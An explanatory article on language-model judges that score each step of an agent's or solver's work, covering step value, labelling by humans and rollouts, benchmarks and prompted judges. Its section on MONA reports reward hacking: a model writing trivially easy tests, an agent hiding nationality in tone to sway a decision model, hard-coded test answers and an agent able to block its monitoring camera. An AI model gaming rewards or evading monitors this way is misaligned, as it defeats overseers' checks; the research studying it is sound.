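# Language models as judges of step value: prompted, fine-tuned and reasoning judges compared

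## What a step-value judge does

A step-value judge is a language model that reads another model's unfinished work and estimates how much the latest step raised or lowered the chance of completing the task correctly. Developers use the estimate to pick the best of several attempts or to reward a model for each step during training. The idea developed in work on written mathematics, where Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, fine-tuned GPT-4 to grade every line of a solution. Researchers now apply it to agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a command line or a web browser.

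A coding agent might receive a bug report, work for 40 steps and submit a patch that fails the project's tests. The tests reveal the failure automatically, but working out which of the 40 steps caused it is much harder. Stating this problem precisely requires a few terms.

A step is one unit of work. For the agent it is one action together with the result that comes back; for a model solving a mathematics problem it is a line or paragraph of reasoning. The whole sequence of steps is the trajectory, and the task plus all steps up to a given point is a prefix. The policy is the model whose steps the judge scores, in this case the coding agent. Step correctness means that a step is free of error, whatever its effect on the result. Step value is the probability that the policy succeeds if it continues from the prefix that ends with this step. Write V(t) for the value of step t, and V(0) for the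 chance of success before the agent has done anything. The advantage of a step is then the change it brings:

A(t) = V(t) − V(t−1)

The table applies these terms to the failed patch, with made-up probabilities.

| Step | What the agent does | Free of error? | Step value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Receives the bug report | | 0.60 | |
| 4 | Reruns a test whose result it already has | Yes | 0.60 | 0 |
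| 7 | Searches a suspect module and finds nothing | Yes | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 9 | Breaks an import with a typo | No | 0.69 | −0.01 |
| 10 | Repairs the import | Yes | 0.70 | +0.01 |
| 12 | Misreads an error trace and settles on the wrong file | No | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| 13–39 | Edits the wrong file, competently | Debatable | 0.15 | 0 |
| 40 | Submits the patch, which fails | Debatable | 0 | −0.15 |

The steps missing from the table leave the value unchanged. The advantages add up to −0.60, which is the final result, 0, minus the starting chance of success, 0.60. In any trajectory, the advantages add up to the final result minus the starting chance, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. They therefore divide the whole gain or loss among the steps, so we can blame step 12 for lowering the agent's chance of success by 0.55.

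Step 4 is correct but has an advantage of zero, because the chance of success stays at 0.60. *VersaPRM* (2025), which trained step judges for subjects beyond mathematics, labels a step "OK" if it is accurate and easy to check but adds little, for instance because it restates earlier information or offers encouragement. In step 7, the search comes back empty, but the agent is better off because it can stop suspecting that module. Agents take many steps like this because they often can't know how an environment behaves until they try something. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had human experts label agent steps +1, 0 or −1. To avoid penalising necessary information-seeking, it used 0 for reasonable steps with little effect on progress, such as a request to a valid web address that returns a "not found" error. Its criteria also give +1 to a step that meaningfully reduces uncertainty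 about the task, so an annotator could defend either 0 or +1 for step 7.

Hand labels and advantage differ most on the edits from step 13 to step 39. Fan and colleagues use an error-propagation rule, under which every step that depends on an earlier mistake gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. The misreading at step 12 therefore produces 29 consecutive negative labels, although 27 of those steps have zero advantage. On GAIA, a set of research questions that require web tools, annotators marked 62.6% of steps in failed trajectories as incorrect, against 12.4% in successful ones. Fan and colleagues take this kind of gap as a sign that failure comes from an accumulation of local mistakes rather than one bad action, but under their rule a single early mistake that many later steps depend on would produce the same percentages.

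Step value is also harder to judge from the text than step correctness. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), which defines advantage in the same way, gives an example in which a model solving a competition geometry problem twice writes, in nearly the same words, that it may have made a mistake. One of these steps did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. The other exposed a wrong sign in the coordinates of a point and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. Du and colleagues estimated these chances by running the model many times from each prefix and counting how often it reached that answer.

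A step's value depends on the policy that finishes the task. A stronger coding agent might have noticed by step 15 that it was editing the wrong file, so step 12 would have lowered its chance of success by less. *Rewarding Progress* (2024), which proposes advantage as the reward for each step, describes the extreme case, in which the policy can succeed from anywhere and its success rates no longer separate good steps from bad ones.

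### The kinds of judge

Any model that outputs a score for each step is a process reward model. The baseline design is the classifier judge, a model fine-tuned to output the score directly, with no written text. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on process labels, which are attached to individual steps rather than to the final outcome. Human labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, giving about 800,000 labels, and the model learned to predict the label at the last token of each step. It can then score every step in one pass over the solution. Lightman and colleagues scored the whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. This works well enough for short solutions, but the product shrinks as steps are added, and 40 steps at 0.95 each give only 0.13. A judge that estimates step value doesn't need to multiply, because the value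 of the latest prefix is already an estimate for the whole attempt.

Classifier judges are quick, but they need many labels and give no reasons, and a developer cannot get a more careful judgment by letting them run for longer. The three alternatives all produce text. A prompted judge is an existing model that a developer asks to rate steps, with no further training. It gives a verdict (the final label or number), usually with a critique (a written assessment of the step). A generative reward model is fine-tuned to write a critique and then a verdict. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a typical format, in which the model writes a rationale and "correct" or "incorrect" for every step, then a yes or no for the whole solution. A reasoning-model judge is a model already trained to deliberate at length before it answers, which a developer then uses to judge steps.

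| Judge | Input | Output | Training it needs for judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier judge | Task and steps so far | One score per step, no text | Large numbers of process labels |
| Prompted judge | The same, plus written instructions | Verdict, usually with a critique | None |
| Generative reward model | Task and steps so far, usually with a short instruction | Critique, then verdict | Process labels and example critiques |
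| Reasoning-model judge | The same as a prompted judge | Long deliberation, then verdict | None beyond its general training |

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier judge on 712,000 process labels and a critique-writing judge on about 8,000. The critique-writing judge started out as a reasoning model, so the rows of the table overlap in practice. A judge that writes words can still supply a number, because, as Khalifa and colleagues note, the probability that the model assigns to the word "correct" can serve as the score.

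### Choosing among attempts

The simplest use of the score is best-of-N. The policy attempts the task N times, the judge scores every attempt, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Lightman and colleagues tried this on 234 questions from recent American science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts at each. The attempt their classifier judge ranked highest was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on final results and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

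Because the judge can score a prefix, its scores can also guide an attempt before it is over. In guided beam search, the system keeps several partial attempts going, extends each by a step, and drops the ones with the lowest scores. This is harder with agents. A wrong line of algebra can simply be discarded, but an agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file, as Fan and colleagues point out. A developer who wants N attempts therefore needs either N disposable copies of the environment or a judge that scores each action before the agent carries it out.

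### Rewarding each action

The score can also serve as a training signal, giving the agent one number per action instead of a single pass or fail for all 40 steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, finds that outcome-only signals become less informative as tasks get longer.

The effect of a judge's score depends heavily on how the training algorithm uses it. Ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) credits each action with its own reward plus the rewards that follow it. An agent can therefore learn an early action purely because it sets up a high reward later, even if no human would approve of the combination. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this multi-step reward hacking and reports experiments designed to produce it. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming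 task and then wrote code to pass them, with a reward at each stage. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write valid but trivially easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on proper tests it had never seen.

Their remedy is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which has two parts. The optimization is myopic: training adjusts each action only according to that action's own reward, and rewards from later steps do not flow back. On its own this would tend to make an agent short-sighted. So an overseer forecasts how much the action improves the prospects of the task, and adds that forecast to the reward:

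reward for an action = immediate reward + overseer's forecast of its usefulness

The forecast estimates the advantage at the time of the action, without using what happened afterwards. A step-value judge would make this forecast. In the coding example, the agent would lose reward at step 12 for picking the wrong file, and it would lose just as much if the patch had later passed by a fluke. In the test-writing experiment, the myopic agent was trained on the same rewards as the ordinary agent, and it had lower measured reward but wrote better code. Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to build the approval. In the one they expect to be right in many cases, the overseer predicts how useful the action is, assuming the agent will carry on but without seeing how.

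Replacing the forecast with a measurement can bring the hacking back. Farquhar and colleagues found this in a second environment, where a model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the rewritten version. They had a frozen model finish the task from each rewritten application and used the result as the approval. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewriting, which swayed the frozen model's decision. They conclude that approval should depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences. This is awkward for anyone building a judge, because the direct way to measure step value is also to finish the task from each prefix and count successes. A judge that was trained on such counts but now only forecasts falls between forecasting and measuring. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) explores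 this intermediate case in a small grid world where the agent can block the camera that monitors it. The project trains two models on sampled behaviour, one to predict the intended conduct and one to predict the hack, and builds the approval from both.

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single action, such as code that hard-codes the answers to the expected tests. The agent also still has an incentive to make each action look good to the overseer, so it can still exploit a judge that is easily swayed. The overseer won't approve an excellent action if it cannot see the action's value, which probably reduces performance somewhat. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring first.

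### ProcessBench

Most comparisons between judges, including those in *ScalePRM* and by Khalifa and colleagues, still use *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024). This mathematics benchmark contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions by twelve language models to problems that range from grade-school to Olympiad level. The judge must return the number of the earliest step that contains an error, or −1 if every step is sound. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics labelled the solutions. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which fewer than three experts agreed, so the hardest cases to judge may be missing.

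The task stops at the first error because people disagree over whether to call the steps after it correct. If a solution computes x = 2 where it should have x = 3, the algebra that follows can be valid but still rest on a wrong number.

The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2ab / (a + b), where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge identifies the exact step that contains the error, and b is the share of sound solutions that it passes as sound. The score is low whenever either accuracy is low. It is not comparable to F1 scores elsewhere in machine learning, which usually combine precision and recall. Zheng and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to judge solutions to the grade-school problems. It passed 100% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 15.5% of the flawed ones, which gives an F1 of 26.8, compared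 with a plain average of 57.8. A judge that calls every solution correct gets an F1 of zero. Prompted reasoning models outperformed the classifier judges from the beginning.

A high F1 is evidence that a judge can assess step correctness in mathematics, but a step's correctness is different from its value. For the coding agent, the right answer under ProcessBench's rules is step 9, the typo that the agent easily fixed one step later, and step 12 is irrelevant. Errors that don't change the result are common in mathematics too. For the Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, 51.8% of the solutions that reached the right final answer contained at least one error.

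## Choosing what to score and obtaining labels

A judge learns to predict whatever its training labels measure, so the choice of target determines which labels to collect. Besides correctness, value and advantage, many datasets include labels for progress, which is a reader's opinion on whether a step moves the task forward. Progress labels are rough estimates of advantage, made without measuring any probabilities.

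| Target | What the label records | What it takes to make one | Does it depend on the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the step contains an error | A person or model able to check the step | No |
| Progress | Whether the step seems to move the task forward | The same, plus a sense of where the attempt is heading | Only loosely |
| Value | The policy's chance of success after the step | Many runs from one prefix and a way to check the final result | Yes |
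| Advantage | The change in that chance | Many runs from the prefixes before and after the step | Yes |

Value suits search, and advantage suits training with a reward for each action. Correctness suits cases where a person will read the judge's reports and fix the errors. A developer who uses a correctness judge to prune attempts may throw away the coding agent's work at step 9 because of a typo that barely affects the outcome.

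### Human annotation

Lightman and colleagues trained their classifier judge on PRM800K, which remains the standard example of human labelling. Labellers produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. The team then removed quality-control items and steps that labellers could not finish, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Applicants had to label 30 test questions and joined only if they matched the researchers' answers at least 75% of the time. Labellers saw the correct final answer to each problem but no worked solution, which might have biased them towards one route.

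The labeling instructions combined correctness with progress. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A positive step also advanced the solution, and everything else was negative. Lightman and colleagues got the best results in scoring whole solutions when they counted neutral steps as positive, which in effect made correctness the target again.

In an early phase, labellers rated several alternatives for each next step and often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps without making progress. The team then had them rate complete solutions instead, stopping at the first negative step in each. This saves a lot of work, but, as in ProcessBench, the steps after the first mistake get no labels.

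Lightman and colleagues also chose which solutions to label. They mostly picked ones that their current judge rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, since the judge had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. They could not afford to test this choice with human labellers, so they used their large judge to label data for smaller ones. In that simulation, the selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as picking solutions at random.

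### Counting successes from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with sampling. They cut a solution off after step t, had a language model finish it N times, and checked each final answer against the known one. If k of the N rollouts succeed, the estimated value is

estimated V(t) = k / N

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning it comes from repeated random sampling. Wang and colleagues call it the soft label. They also tried a hard label, which is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise. They labelled about 440,000 solutions to grade-school and competition problems, using eight rollouts per step, and trained their judge on the hard labels because these fit into ordinary language-model training.

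The hard label is a poor measure of value. With N rollouts, a step with value V gets a positive hard label with probability 1 − (1 − V)^N. The coding agent's worst step has a value of 0.15, but with eight rollouts it would still get a positive label 73% of the time. Adding rollouts makes this worse, because eventually one of them succeeds from almost any step. When Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand, hard labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts and less accurate with more, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels.

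Even so, their judge picked better solutions to competition problems than one trained on PRM800K. This doesn't show that each rollout label was better than a human one, because Wang and colleagues had about four times as much data, and it came from open models like those they were testing, whereas PRM800K came from GPT-4. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) later reported that judges trained on rollout labels did worse than those trained on human labels or on a model's judgments. It attributes this to noise and to the labels' dependence on the policy, which can reach a right answer through wrong steps. Its main evidence is ProcessBench, which tests whether steps are correct, so judges trained on labels that estimate value are at a disadvantage. In best-of-N, the judge trained on rollout labels was about as good as the one trained on a model's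 judgments.

### The error in a rollout label

A rollout label is a proportion from a small sample, so we can calculate how far it is likely to stray. Its standard error is

SE = √( V(1 − V) / N )

The standard error of a value estimate is largest at V = 0.5, where it is about 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.07 with 50. Advantage is the difference between two such estimates. If the two sets of rollouts are independent, their variances add, so when the variances are equal, the standard error of the advantage is √2, or about 1.4, times that of either estimate.

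A trajectory of 100 steps has 100 prefixes to sample from, ranging from the task alone to the task plus the first 99 steps. The full trajectory needs no rollout because its result is already known. If each rollout is as long as the rest of the original trajectory, one rollout from every prefix takes 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 steps.

| Rollouts per prefix | Standard error of a value at 0.5 | Standard error of an advantage | Rollouts for 100 steps | Steps the policy must run |
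|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 800 | 40,400 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 5,000 | 252,500 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 20,000 | 1,010,000 |

Suppose that none of the 100 steps has any effect and the chance of success stays at 0.5. With 8 rollouts per prefix, the biggest apparent drop would typically be around 0.6, which is larger than the real damage done by the coding agent's step 12. With 50 rollouts it would be around 0.25, and step 12 would stand out. Even with 200 rollouts, an advantage of +0.10, like that of the agent's useful search in step 7, is only twice the standard error. Errors in neighbouring advantages are also correlated, because the estimate after step t is added when calculating the advantage of step t and subtracted when calculating that of step t + 1, so an unlucky batch of rollouts makes one step look harmful and the next look helpful.

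Finding only where an attempt went wrong takes much less sampling than estimating the value of every step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to look for the first error. For an attempt with 100 steps, the search tests about seven prefixes, or 350 rollouts at 50 per prefix. It works only if the chance of success drops at the error and stays low.

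Running more rollouts doesn't remove the labels' dependence on the policy. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that a flawed step gets too high a label when the policy corrects the flaw in the rollouts. The label is too high as a measure of the step's correctness, but not as a measure of its value. *Athena* (2025), which trains judges for problems that combine text and images, deals with this dependence by running rollouts with both a weak and a strong model and keeping only the steps on which their labels agree.

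### Labels from a stronger model

A developer can also ask a stronger model to mark the errors, which requires neither rollouts nor a known answer. *ScalePRM* samples many independent verifications of each step and combines them into one label. Voting averages out random mistakes but cannot correct an error that the verifying model makes every time.

The quality of these labels depends on what the labeller is asked to judge. *PRO-Step* (2026) used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to label steps for a system that answers questions by searching documents. The researchers relabelled 50 trajectories by hand and agreed with the model on 84% of steps. They also compared its labels with those of a frontier model using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning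 steps, where the labeller had to decide whether the text added new and useful information. Two models that largely agree on whether an answer is right may therefore agree much less on whether a reasoning step made progress, although the 0.12 is a rough estimate because reasoning steps made up only 10% of the comparison.

A model's judgments can also filter rollout labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports filtering 860,000 samples to keep only those where the rollouts and the model located the error at the same step. About 40% remained, and a judge trained on them matched one trained on the model's judgments alone.

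### Relative progress labels

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, combine rollouts with a model's judgments to train a generative reward model. They divide the success rate after a step by the success rate before it:

P(t) = V(t) / V(t−1)

A step gets a positive label if P(t) is at least 0.8. Zhao and colleagues run between 32 and 128 rollouts per step and use more on problems that the policy rarely solves.

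The coding agent's step 12 had a starting chance of success of 0.60, so the rule prescribes 64 rollouts. If 45 of the 64 succeed from the prefix before step 12 and 10 succeed from the prefix after it, the ratio is 10/45, or 0.22, and the step gets a negative label. For the typo in step 9, the counts might be 45 before and 44 after, a ratio of 0.98, so the typo gets a positive label.

A cutoff below 1.0 allows for noise in the rollouts. With a cutoff of 1.0, nearly half of all harmless steps would get a negative label because the second batch of rollouts happened to do slightly worse than the first. With a cutoff of 0.8 and a true value of 0.5, about 10% would be mislabeled with 64 rollouts and 31% with 8. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on ProcessBench, a cutoff of 0.8 gave an average F1 of 75.2, compared with 72.3 for a cutoff of 1.0 and 73.2 for hard labels.

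The ratio can rank steps in a different order from advantage. A step that lowers the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.84 and passes, even though its advantage is −0.15. A step that lowers it from 0.10 to 0.05 has a smaller loss, with an advantage of −0.05, but its ratio is 0.5 and it fails.

After computing these labels, Zhao and colleagues ask QwQ-32B to check each solution, partly by writing and running code, and to name the first wrong step. They discard the whole solution if any of its labels disagrees with the model's verdict, which removes about 51% of the data and leaves 23,000 training examples. On the coding trajectory, a model looking for errors would name step 9, but the rollout labels first turn negative at step 12, so the filter would discard the trajectory. The filter therefore tends to remove cases in which a step's correctness and its value differ. That's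 reasonable for training a judge of mathematical correctness, but for a judge of step value it removes the best examples of mistakes that don't matter.

### Why rollouts are impractical for many agents

Rollouts have the same problem as search with agents. Actions change the environment, so each attempt needs its own copy of it. Running 50 rollouts from step 40 requires 50 copies of everything as it stood after that step, including files, databases, login sessions and anyone the agent has been talking to.

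If a coding agent runs in a sealed container, the developer can save a snapshot and restore it. Without snapshots, the developer can instead reset the environment and replay the first 40 actions, but this only works if every action gets the same response as before. A live booking site may have changed its prices, and a customer will remember the first conversation. If the task involves email, each of the 50 rollouts might send another message. Simulated users and websites avoid these problems, but the labels then measure success in the simulation.

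Even with perfect snapshots, labeling one trajectory with 50 rollouts per prefix requires 252,500 steps, which would take 29 days at ten seconds per step. Running the rollouts in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the compute.

### Signals that need no new labels

A program can check some steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives such checks from each tool's declared input and output types, so they need no step labels or trained judge. A check like this could catch a malformed tool call but not the misreading in step 12, which violates no declared type.

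Agreement between models is another signal that needs no labels. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) rewards a small model for giving the answer that a panel of other models agrees on. This raised the small model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 4.5 points, compared with 5.5 points when it was trained on the true answers and 1.5 when it was trained on its own most common answer. The method rates whole attempts rather than steps, but the panel's answer might replace the known answer that rollouts require.

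Progress Advantage does produce a score for each step. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, derive it from reinforcement learning that the policy's developer has usually already done. This training typically rewards success but penalises the model for drifting away from the version it started as, called the reference policy. If β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each token by a factor that depends on that token's advantage:

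trained probability = reference probability × exp(advantage / β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

advantage = β × log(trained probability / reference probability)

Suppose the reference policy chooses an action with probability 0.10 and the trained policy chooses it with probability 0.30. Training has made the action more likely, so its score, the log ratio, is positive (log 3, or about +1.1) and the action counts as helpful. If the probability had fallen from 0.20 to 0.05, the score would be about −1.4. Computing the scores takes one pass of each model over the trajectory, with no rollouts. Since β is usually unknown, the scores can rank steps but do not give a probability of success.

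Earlier work used the same ratio to recover the training reward, but that works only if each action has one possible outcome. Oh and colleagues show that the advantage formula holds even when the environment responds unpredictably, because it averages over the possible responses. The score therefore rates the agent's decision before the result comes back. In step 7, it would rate the choice to search that module, whereas the advantage of +0.10 also includes what the agent learned from finding nothing.

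Oh and colleagues tested the score on four sets of agent tasks that involve tool calls, online shopping, office work and airline customer service. They sampled eight attempts at each task and used each method to pick one. The table shows average success rates for two small open models.

| How the attempt is chosen | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight attempts | 33.1% | 54.7% |
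| ThinkPRM-14B, the critique-writing judge of Khalifa and colleagues | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| Progress Advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| A perfect choice every time | 45.4% | 67.5% |

Progress Advantage achieved about half of the possible improvement, while a judge trained on mathematics achieved almost none. Most of its gains came from shopping and airline service. On the office tasks, Progress Advantage did worse than running the model once with no random sampling. In a separate shopping test with a third model, it chose a successful attempt 35% of the time, compared with 33% for a judge trained on shopping trajectories. However, that is a difference of two tasks in 100.

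The score can also predict whether a finished attempt succeeded. AUROC measures this as the chance that a successful attempt scores higher than a failed one, with 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over four models, Progress Advantage reached 0.78 on airline tasks and 0.67 on retail tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a prompted judge, reached 0.64 and 0.82. The airline set had only 50 tasks, and the 95% confidence intervals for single models were about 0.36 wide on average. Oh and colleagues do not claim a statistically significant improvement.

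These results are also somewhat optimistic. The method scores individual tokens, so the developer must choose how to combine those scores into step scores and then a trajectory score. Oh and colleagues tried 25 combinations and reported the best for each setting. With one fixed combination per application, Progress Advantage still ranked first of eight methods at choosing attempts but fell behind the Claude judge at predicting success. The researchers picked the fixed combinations using the same benchmarks, so a developer with a new task should expect somewhat worse results.

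The derivation also assumes that the trained model is optimal for its reward and that its true reference policy is available. Developers rarely publish every intermediate version, so the tests mostly use the public base model instead. To measure the effect of this substitution, Oh and colleagues trained a small model on a puzzle game and kept the true reference policy. With that policy, they picked a successful attempt on all 64 puzzles, but with the base model they beat random choice by only 4.1 points. A laboratory that keeps its own checkpoints can avoid this problem, but someone with only API access to the policy usually cannot compute the score at all. The score also reflects whatever reward the policy was trained on, so if the policy learned to exploit a flawed test, the exploit will probably score as progress.

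## Prompting an existing model to judge steps

A developer who cannot compute Progress Advantage can still use a prompted judge. This needs only access to a capable model, which can be unrelated to the policy. The developer writes a prompt containing instructions and the agent's work, then reads a verdict from the model's reply.

### What goes into the prompt

A prompt for judging one step normally contains the task, the prefix, the step, the criteria and the required output format. For an agent, it should also list the available tools so that the judge can tell whether the agent overlooked a better one. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses such a prompt for customer-service and data-science agents. It contains the tools, the history, the current step and examples of errors, such as faulty reasoning or a tool call with the wrong arguments. The judge writes its reasoning,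 then a short critique, then an error type or "none".

The criteria determine what the judge actually scores. Pisupati and colleagues tell the judge to flag repeated and unnecessary actions, so it should flag step 4 of the coding agent's trajectory, the redundant test run, although that step left the chance of success unchanged. It should also flag the harmless typo in step 9. To score step value, the developer has to ask about the final result instead. Here is an invented prompt for step 12, where the agent misreads an error trace:

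```
You are reviewing a coding agent's work. Judge its latest step.

TASK: Invoices show the wrong total when a customer uses a
discount code. Find and fix the bug.
TOOLS: search files, read file, edit file, run tests
STEPS SO FAR: [steps 1 to 11, with the output of each]
LATEST STEP:
  Action: run the discount test
  Result: FAILED. invoice.py line 88 received total=100.00
          from pricing.py line 41; expected 90.00
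  Agent's conclusion: the bug is in invoice.py

How likely is this agent to complete the task from here?
Ignore flaws that will not affect the final result.
Reply only with JSON:
{"critique": "<at most two sentences>", "chance": <0 to 100>}
```

A good judge might return:

```
{"critique": "The total was already wrong when it left pricing.py,
so the agent is about to edit the wrong file. It may recover if it
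checks the caller.", "chance": 25}
```

To estimate the advantage of step 12, the developer asks the judge the same question after step 11 and subtracts that answer from the one after step 12. If the judge answered 70 after step 11, the advantage is −45 points. As with rollouts, errors in both estimates affect the difference. The judge also has little information about the policy, because its input shows how the agent handled the first 11 steps but not how often the agent recovers from a mistake. Its numbers are therefore safer to use for ranking steps than as probabilities, unless the developer has checked them against real success rates.

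When a judge doesn't see the result of the latest step, its judgment becomes the kind of forecast that Farquhar and colleagues' myopic training requires. The judges in *Counsel*, for example, see the agent's tool call but not the tool's reply.

### One call per step or one per trajectory

The developer can make a separate call for every step or ask for all the scores at once. With separate calls, the judge reads the prefix again each time, so the cost grows roughly with the square of the trajectory's length. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) gives the formulas. If the instructions take C tokens and each of n steps takes T tokens, the input comes to

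one call: C + nT

one call per step: nC + T × n(n + 1) / 2

For 40 steps of 1,000 tokens and 500 tokens of instructions, that is 40,500 tokens for one call and 840,000 for 40 calls.

When a judge reads the whole trajectory in one call, its input also includes the outcome, so it scores the steps with hindsight. *ARCO* (2026) uses this arrangement to produce training data for a judge. The model must return one entry per step, in order, and the step scores must add up to the final reward. The sum requirement forces the model to give credit even when an attempt succeeds by luck, which is a problem if the scores are meant to reward good decisions.

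Pisupati and colleagues called the judge once per step and showed it only the prefix. Professional annotators, who could see the whole trajectory, then checked every step that a judge had flagged. Qwen3-235B, an open model without a reasoning mode, flagged 248 steps, and 87% of them contained an error. GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model, flagged 430 steps at its high reasoning setting, and 84% contained an error. At its low setting it flagged 453, but only 59% contained an error. The judges' critiques were less reliable than their flags. Annotators fully accepted 60% of the critiques from Qwen3, 58% from GPT-OSS-120B at the high setting and 35% at the low setting. Nobody looked for errors that all the judges had missed, but GPT-OSS-120B at the high setting found 362 real errors and Qwen3 found 216, so Qwen3 must have missed at least 146.

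### Turning the reply into a score

The simplest method is to take the number or label that the judge writes. These numbers are often unstable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models rate the same response ten times and found that at least one rating in five differed from the most common one. Ties are also common. When Llama 70B scored pairs of responses, it gave the better one a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and the same score in 42.5%. *SeekJudge* (2026), which judges agents that operate a computer, has the model assign each step to one of nine described classes, each with a fixed score. The judge doesn't have to decide what a 6 means, but two steps in the same class still tie.

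If the API exposes token probabilities, the developer can recover more information. For a yes-or-no verdict, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses

score = p(yes) / ( p(yes) + p(no) )

where each probability is summed over the spellings of the word. Two steps with scores of 0.55 and 0.95 both come out as "yes" if the developer reads only the most likely word. For a numerical scale, the equivalent is the expected score, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that a judge gives one step a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another step a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 1. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.4 and 2.8. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues for expected scores on these grounds.

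The program must read the probabilities at the position where the judge gives its verdict. A common shortcut is to read only the first token of the reply, which avoids generating text. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested this on small open models that compared two responses and were told to answer with exactly one character. Three Qwen3 models would have started with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs from a set of technical questions. When the program forced a verdict from the first token on those pairs, the verdict almost always favored whichever response came first. Swapping the two responses reversed 90% of these forced verdicts, compared with 48% when the judge could finish writing. A judge of single steps can't be biased by the order of two responses, but a forced "yes" could be just as uninformative. Checking how often the judge starts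 with a verdict takes one pass per item and no labels.

### Planted errors in research agents

*Time to REFLECT* (May 2026) introduces REFLECT, a benchmark that tests prompted judges on research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a report with citations. The researchers took trajectories from strong agents and had a language model rewrite one step, or one passage of the report, to add a specific kind of error, leaving everything else unchanged. In one example, the original step explains why the agent's first search failed and what to look for next, while the edited step only restates the goal. Two annotators checked that each edited version contained the error and that the original did not, and they agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. The benchmark has 140 pairs with errors in reasoning, 132 with errors in tool use and 200 with errors in the report.

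The judge scores both versions and passes only if it gives the original a higher score. Because a tie counts as a failure, a judge can do much worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen3-32B got 0% on the reasoning errors, most likely because it gave both versions of a long trajectory the same score.

The researchers first had 14 models score whole trajectories and reports with a rubric, a list of separate dimensions to rate. GPT-OSS-120B had the best result on reasoning errors (45.7%), and GPT-5.3-Codex had the best results on tool-use errors (54.5%) and reports (47.5%). A model's performance in one area poorly predicted its performance in the others. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 detected 53.0% of the tool-use errors but only 19.3% of the reasoning errors.

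They then compared this holistic judging with fine-grained judging, in which the model sees the task, the prefix and one candidate step. With the rubric, the model rates the step's relevance, quality and contribution from 1 to 5, and the researchers average the three ratings. Without the rubric, it gives a single score from 1 to 10. The table shows the percentage of reasoning errors that four models detected.

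| Judge | Whole trajectory, single score | Whole trajectory, rubric | One step, single score | One step, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6 | 0.7 | 25.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.3 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 24.1 | 55.7 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9 | 37.1 | 56.4 | 55.7 |

Judging one step at a time improved every result by 19 to 34 points. Part of the gain comes from showing the judge the exact step that contains the error. The accuracy figure doesn't measure how often the judge would mark down sound steps, which matters when scoring a full trajectory. It is also weak evidence about step value, because the researchers left the later steps unchanged and never measured whether a planted error lowered the agent's chance of success. A judge that ignored harmless errors would therefore lose points.

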